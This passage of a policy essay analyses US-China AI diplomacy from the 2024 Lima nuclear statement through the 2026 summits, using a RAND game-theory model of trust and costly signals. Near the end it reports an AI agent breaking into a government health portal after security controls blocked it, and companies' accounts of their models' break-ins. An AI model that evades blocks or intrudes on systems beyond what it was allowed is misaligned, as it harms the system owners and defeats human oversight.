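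RAND's model of the race helps explain why this agreement was possible when a pause was not. The less a country could gain by cheating, the less its rival needs to trust it. Most countries would gain almost nothing by letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, so even a very suspicious government can hold back without much risk.

A state may gain a little from automating nuclear launch. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass the power to launch to a small crew in a bunker if sensors detected nuclear explosions and the leadership had gone silent. People stayed in the chain of command, but the system shows why a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might want a more automatic response. China has more reason to worry about such a strike than the US does because its arsenal is smaller. It may therefore have given up slightly more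 in Lima than the US, which had already adopted a stricter rule.

The agreement includes no means of verification, and it is hard to imagine one. Sullivan observes that algorithms are much harder to count than missiles and warheads. To confirm that people control the launch decision, inspectors would have to study command systems that are among both countries' most closely guarded secrets. The lack of verification matters little as long as neither side wants to cheat. Countries would have more reason to cheat on a ban on superintelligence, because a secret project might bring its owner dominance, so the Lima statement is a weak precedent for such a ban.

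Sullivan most valued having an agreement of any kind. He told reporters in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He thought the long-term danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything" in either field. "You need to start somewhere," he said. By this argument, the subject of the first agreement hardly matters as long as the two governments go on to harder ones, but they did not do so in the next 18 months.

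### What has happened to it since January 2025

Sullivan said in Lima that he had no assurances from Donald Trump's team about the agreement. He later told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the team during the transition to continue the AI dialogue with China, but that they did not seem particularly interested. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. China signed the summit's declaration and the US did not.

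Neither government appears to have withdrawn the Lima statement. They came closest to renewing it when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, two months after they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's name for AI). He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

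As Bessent describes it, the new agreement covers major military actions, which surely include nuclear strikes as well as conventional attacks, so it is broader than what Biden obtained. But its wording is looser. A person who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds is "involved" in the decision without having much control over it, and someone would have to define "major". Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons or the 2024 statement, and his account is an American description of what Xi accepted, so the agreement is at best a partial reaffirmation of that statement.

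He also insisted that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. The US government apparently sees no conflict between keeping people in charge of weapons and racing to build better AI. A US government that held the self-defeat belief would have trouble treating the two as separate.

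Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that day. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that the three reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but set no date for it. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had used the same formula in 1985. It concerns whether to fight a nuclear war, not whether humans control the decision to launch. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) lists UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear war as the subjects the leaders agreed on, but not AI. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American group, welcomed the reaffirmation but said that "much more than rhetoric" was needed. Russia's signature is still of some interest because Moscow had opposed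 language like that of the Lima statement.

People outside government still treat the 2024 statement as a model. Some in the AI industry have advised the Trump administration to seek similarly narrow deals instead of one sweeping agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times. China Books Review's *Before parity* calls the statement perhaps the most important commitment the Biden administration secured, and proposes extending its principle to biological threats that AI makes worse. The principle may not transfer well, because the two presidents already control the decision to launch nuclear weapons, but neither controls everyone who might use AI to design a virus. Requiring a human decision also would not stop a person who chose to do so.

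## The 2026 summits and what each government knows of the other's fear

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They discussed AI at every meeting, so each leader had a chance to learn whether the other feared losing control of it. This matters because two governments that both fear this will still race if each doubts the other's fear.

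### Two frightened governments can still race

In RAND's game, the trust a government needs before it holds back equals the gain from accelerating (g) divided by the shared loss it fears (c). With a gain of 1.6 and a feared loss of 5, the required trust is 32 percent.

Suppose that leaders in both capitals put the cost at 5, but neither side knows that the other does. Chinese leaders have read Trump's posts calling AI risk a hoax. They see only a 20 percent chance that the Americans are this frightened, and they expect an unafraid America to race. Because 20 percent is below the 32 percent needed for holding back to make sense, China races. American leaders see a 50 percent chance that the Chinese are frightened, which would be enough if every frightened government held back. But if they know how little the Chinese believe in American fear, they will expect even a frightened China to race,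 and they will race too. Each country gets 1, although each would get 6 if both held back.

If a spy brought the Americans proof that China was afraid, they would not change their decision, because they would still think China doubted that the Americans were afraid. Restraint therefore depends on something close to common knowledge of both sides' fear.

Governments can hold back without complete common knowledge of each other's fear. If each were 70 percent sure that the other was frightened, and 70 percent sure that a frightened rival would trust it enough to hold back, its overall trust would be 49 percent. That is enough when the feared cost is 5. When the feared cost is 16, the required trust is only 10 percent, so a one-in-three chance on each count would be enough.

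Neither government can tell from the other's statements whether it fears uncontrollable AI, because a government that intends to race has as much reason to claim that fear as one that intends to hold back.

### From Beijing to the eve of the Washington summit

In May, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to an October 5 episode of the Chinese state television program *World Weekly*. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, told the program that they had reached only an intention in principle. At the time, Bessent described the dialogue in terms of keeping powerful models away from "non-state" actors. Beijing therefore learned that Trump's government would talk about AI, as Biden's had in Geneva, but heard little to suggest that Washington feared uncontrollable AI.

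The next high-level contact after the July break-ins came on August 24 and was less official. Wang Huning, one of the most senior members of the Politburo, met Americans who had come to Beijing for talks between officials and outside experts. Xinhua's *China's top political advisor meets U.S. delegates* (2026) reports that the American side agreed the two countries should guard against risks such as those from AI. This was weak evidence of Trump's views, because such delegates cannot commit their government and a Chinese state agency wrote the summary.

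Around the same time, Chinese state television published the commentary in which it asked both governments to separate a "genuine security threat" from "technological competition". When either government warns about AI, the other must work out whether it is afraid or wants an advantage. As a test, the commentary proposed that American rules should bind American companies too. A rule that restricts only Chinese companies, like the chip controls, helps the United States compete whether or not its government is afraid, while a rule that also restricts American companies has a downside for the United States.

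Beijing was in effect asking Washington to show its fear in a way that would be hard to fake. But neither of the broadcaster's conditions required Chinese companies to go first. Security threats are hardest to distinguish from competition in the case of superintelligence, which would be both the greatest threat and, to anyone who expects the winner to take all, the greatest prize. Governments could more easily agree that an AI agent attacking a hospital is a security threat and that a cheaper chatbot is competition.

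In September the two governments discussed AI during their eighth round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On September 21, Sing Tao Daily reported that Bessent hoped the two sides would agree on the main dangers, including runaway agents. He had been far less specific in May. However, a negotiator who hears about runaway AI during trade talks has some reason to suspect a bargaining tactic. The Chinese side had turned the Geneva talks to export controls in 2024, and the 2026 arrangement made it even easier to do so again.

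### What the leaders said in Washington

On September 24, at the White House, Xi said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility" to develop AI for good and keep it "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes this as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Trump spoke more generally about common interests.

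Hours earlier, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", adding, "That is China's position also." He named the Department of Justice as America's guardrail. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reports that, two days before, he had told the United Nations the US would reject any global mechanism to control the technology.

The two positions are more compatible than they look. Xi did not propose to delay or forbid anything, and a government can promise human control while building AI as fast as it can. Trump rejected regulation, which a leader might do because he thinks companies can control their systems without it. But an American president who held the self-defeat belief would probably not want to leave the race unchanged.

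According to the Chinese foreign ministry's summary of the private talks, Xi proposed that the countries "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", and also said that people must keep it under control. In the same summary, Trump says that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. The White House had published no summary of its own by the next morning.

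Each side thus described the other's leader as sharing its own leader's view. Trump told Americans that Xi wanted AI left alone, while China's foreign ministry told Chinese readers that Trump was thinking about the future of humanity. Trump may well have said so in private, in which case Xi heard a concern that American voters did not. But an adviser in either capital who relied on public accounts could not tell which version of Trump's views was accurate, and the two governments cannot build common knowledge from conflicting accounts.

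### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments announced their agreement in separate but nearly identical texts, which ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints together. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a channel for incidents. The Chinese text includes both, but it gives the date of the next exchange as "in November" rather than "by November" and calls the technology AI. Berkowitz reports the White House's claim that the two sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", but the announcement in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the eight-point list in 深圳新闻网's *中美八项成果共识，全球瞩目* (2026) both still call it AI.

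Neither text mentions loss of control or misuse. "Risks" could include a superintelligence that defeats its builder, but also fraud, job losses or a rival's hacking. The 2023 Bletchley Declaration did mention problems of control. Only the Chinese summary of the private talks mentions misuse, and Washington did not sign it. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese economic news site 中国经济网, presents the dialogue mainly as protection against malicious use, though it also lists keeping systems controllable as a topic.

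Officials left the practical questions for later. A Chinese source close to the negotiations said that time had been too short for specifics, according to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an October commentary by an account linked to state television. It proposed the following questions for November:

- What counts as a major risk, and which kinds of model behavior are a serious loss of control?
- Which incidents must each side report, how quickly, and with what information?
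- What happens if a government fails to report one?

The first question could have led to a real discussion of superintelligence. If the two governments defined serious loss of control only as an agent breaking into a network, they would be preparing for accidents that people can repair. Including a system that nobody could switch off would show each government that the other took the larger danger seriously enough to put it in writing.

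The channel is mainly meant for handling accidents. An American AI agent that broke into a Chinese ministry would look like an American attack, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. Bessent had this kind of danger in mind on November 10 when he spoke of preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Chinese television compared the channel to the hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The comparison is fair, but discouraging for anyone who hopes the channel will slow the race, because the superpowers' combined nuclear arsenals kept growing for another two decades.

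Rudd said in early October that he understood the channel was already running. But six weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff it or what would follow an alert. At the summit, the governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, although analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

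### Did the November dialogue take place?

It is unclear whether officials held a separate AI session in November. On October 8 a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told him to ask the responsible department, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. Bessent said on November 10 that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. On November 24, five days after that meeting, 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as set for November and did not report that one had taken place. The two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange, or officials may have met without publicity.

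The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for more coordination against AI safety risks and repeated that AI must always remain under human control. It attributes no remark about AI to Trump, though the foreign ministry's summary in September did. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders favored at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum was.

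Even this was a change for Trump. Eight weeks earlier, he had wanted to leave AI exactly where it was. The midterm elections, which had given him a reason to dismiss the danger, were now over. But he said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation to suppress the technology.

The other result was the agreement Bessent announced on human involvement in military decisions, a broader but looser successor to the 2024 nuclear statement. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the new agreement would work.

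Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting, with a brief hug, that left the chip dispute unresolved. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

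### What a signal has to cost

RAND's payoffs show roughly how much a government would have to give up to signal its fear convincingly. Consider a government that puts the shared cost at only 1 and intends to race. Fooling a frightened rival into holding back would raise its payoff from 5 to 6.6, so it would give up as much as 1.6 to look frightened. A government that really puts the shared cost at 5 would give up as much as 5 to be believed, because mutual restraint would raise its payoff from 1 to 6. An act therefore reveals fear if it requires giving up more than 1.6 and less than 5, or more generally more than g and less than c.

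These limits assume that the signal is certain to work. If it has a one-in-five chance of working, the limits fall to 0.32 and 1. A frightened government will therefore make smaller gestures if it doubts its rival, and the rival may not notice them.

If frightened and unafraid leaders behave only slightly differently, their behavior changes a suspicious government's mind only slightly. Suppose Beijing sees a 20 percent chance that American leaders are frightened. Suppose also that a frightened president would give a worried speech 90 percent of the time, and an unafraid one 60 percent. After the speech, Beijing's estimate should rise to 27 percent, still short of the 32 percent it needs. If a frightened president would instead halt a major training run half the time, and an unafraid one only 5 percent of the time, a halt should raise the estimate from 20 to 71 percent.

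None of the diplomatic acts of 2026 comes close to that standard:

| Act | Why an unafraid government might do it |
|---|---|
| Xi's calls for human control | A cautious America would be easier to catch |
| Trump's agreement to a dialogue | It commits him to nothing and keeps relations friendly |
| The incident channel | It helps prevent retaliation for an accident |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Commanders want this anyway, and nobody can check it |
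| Exchanging testing methods, as Bessent proposed | Better tests also make products more reliable |

Xi has called for human control of AI in Shanghai, Washington and Shenzhen. The repetition may bind him a little, since Chinese officials treat a leader's phrases as guidance. But China is behind in the race, and even a Chinese government that did not fear losing control of AI would say the same things because they might slow the United States down. The US government therefore has reason to discount Xi's statements even if he is sincere.

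Trump's denials are harder to explain as an attempt to deceive Beijing. A president who wanted China to slow down would do better to sound frightened, so Chinese leaders have some reason to believe that Trump, who calls the danger a hoax, does not fear it. But he could have denied a real fear to please voters, or to win concessions in return for any restraint. If he does share the fear, his posts have made it much harder for China to tell.

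The new chip restrictions cost American companies sales, but they are not evidence that the US government fears losing control of AI. A government that wanted only to win the race would impose them too, and Bessent defended America's lead the day after the Shenzhen meeting.

### Acts that would reveal more

Sharing data about incidents would be more convincing evidence of fear than opening a channel for it. A government that reported an AI's escape would embarrass one of its own companies and might reveal what its best models could do. American companies have published accounts of their models' break-ins, and China's standards committee appears to have used them. But neither government is publicly known to have sent the other an alert or the technical records of an incident.

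A Chinese report of a Chinese model failing would be particularly informative. State television has so far shown American failures. *World Weekly* described an OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government health portal in June after security controls blocked it, and an American military system that mistook a merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material. The program also broadcast Geoffrey Hinton's argument that Washington and Moscow cooperated against nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country wants AI to take over. His argument comes close to the self-defeat belief, but a government that tells its public only about foreign accidents may be worried mainly about foreign laboratories.

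OpenAI and Anthropic have paused work at a visible disadvantage to themselves, but neither government is known to have ordered a delay because it feared losing control of AI. The Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic seems to have been about misuse. Beijing would have much better evidence of American fear if Washington stopped its leading company from training a stronger model, said that nobody could yet control it, and accepted that China might use the time to catch up. China could send a similar signal by holding back a model that was about to match the best American ones. To be convincing, either delay would have to be more damaging than Anthropic's six weeks, which a government without this fear could easily accept.

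A smaller step would be to agree on what developers must do before they release a model. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposes this in 财新网 as the next subject for the dialogue. Such duties would fall on each government's own companies, so they would meet the test that Chinese state television set for Washington. They would reveal more if they applied before training or internal use, because a superintelligence might escape during either stage, before release.

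Neither government has publicly agreed to let the other inspect its AI laboratories. The outside auditors that American companies have promised to hire will not report to Beijing. Agreeing to inspection is an especially useful signal because a cheating government would reveal its whole plan, while an honest one would reveal some secrets. Those secrets are still valuable, and both militaries would object. Letting each other's engineers test models already on the market would expose less and could be a first step. State television raised the possibility of joint testing before the Washington summit, but neither government has announced any.
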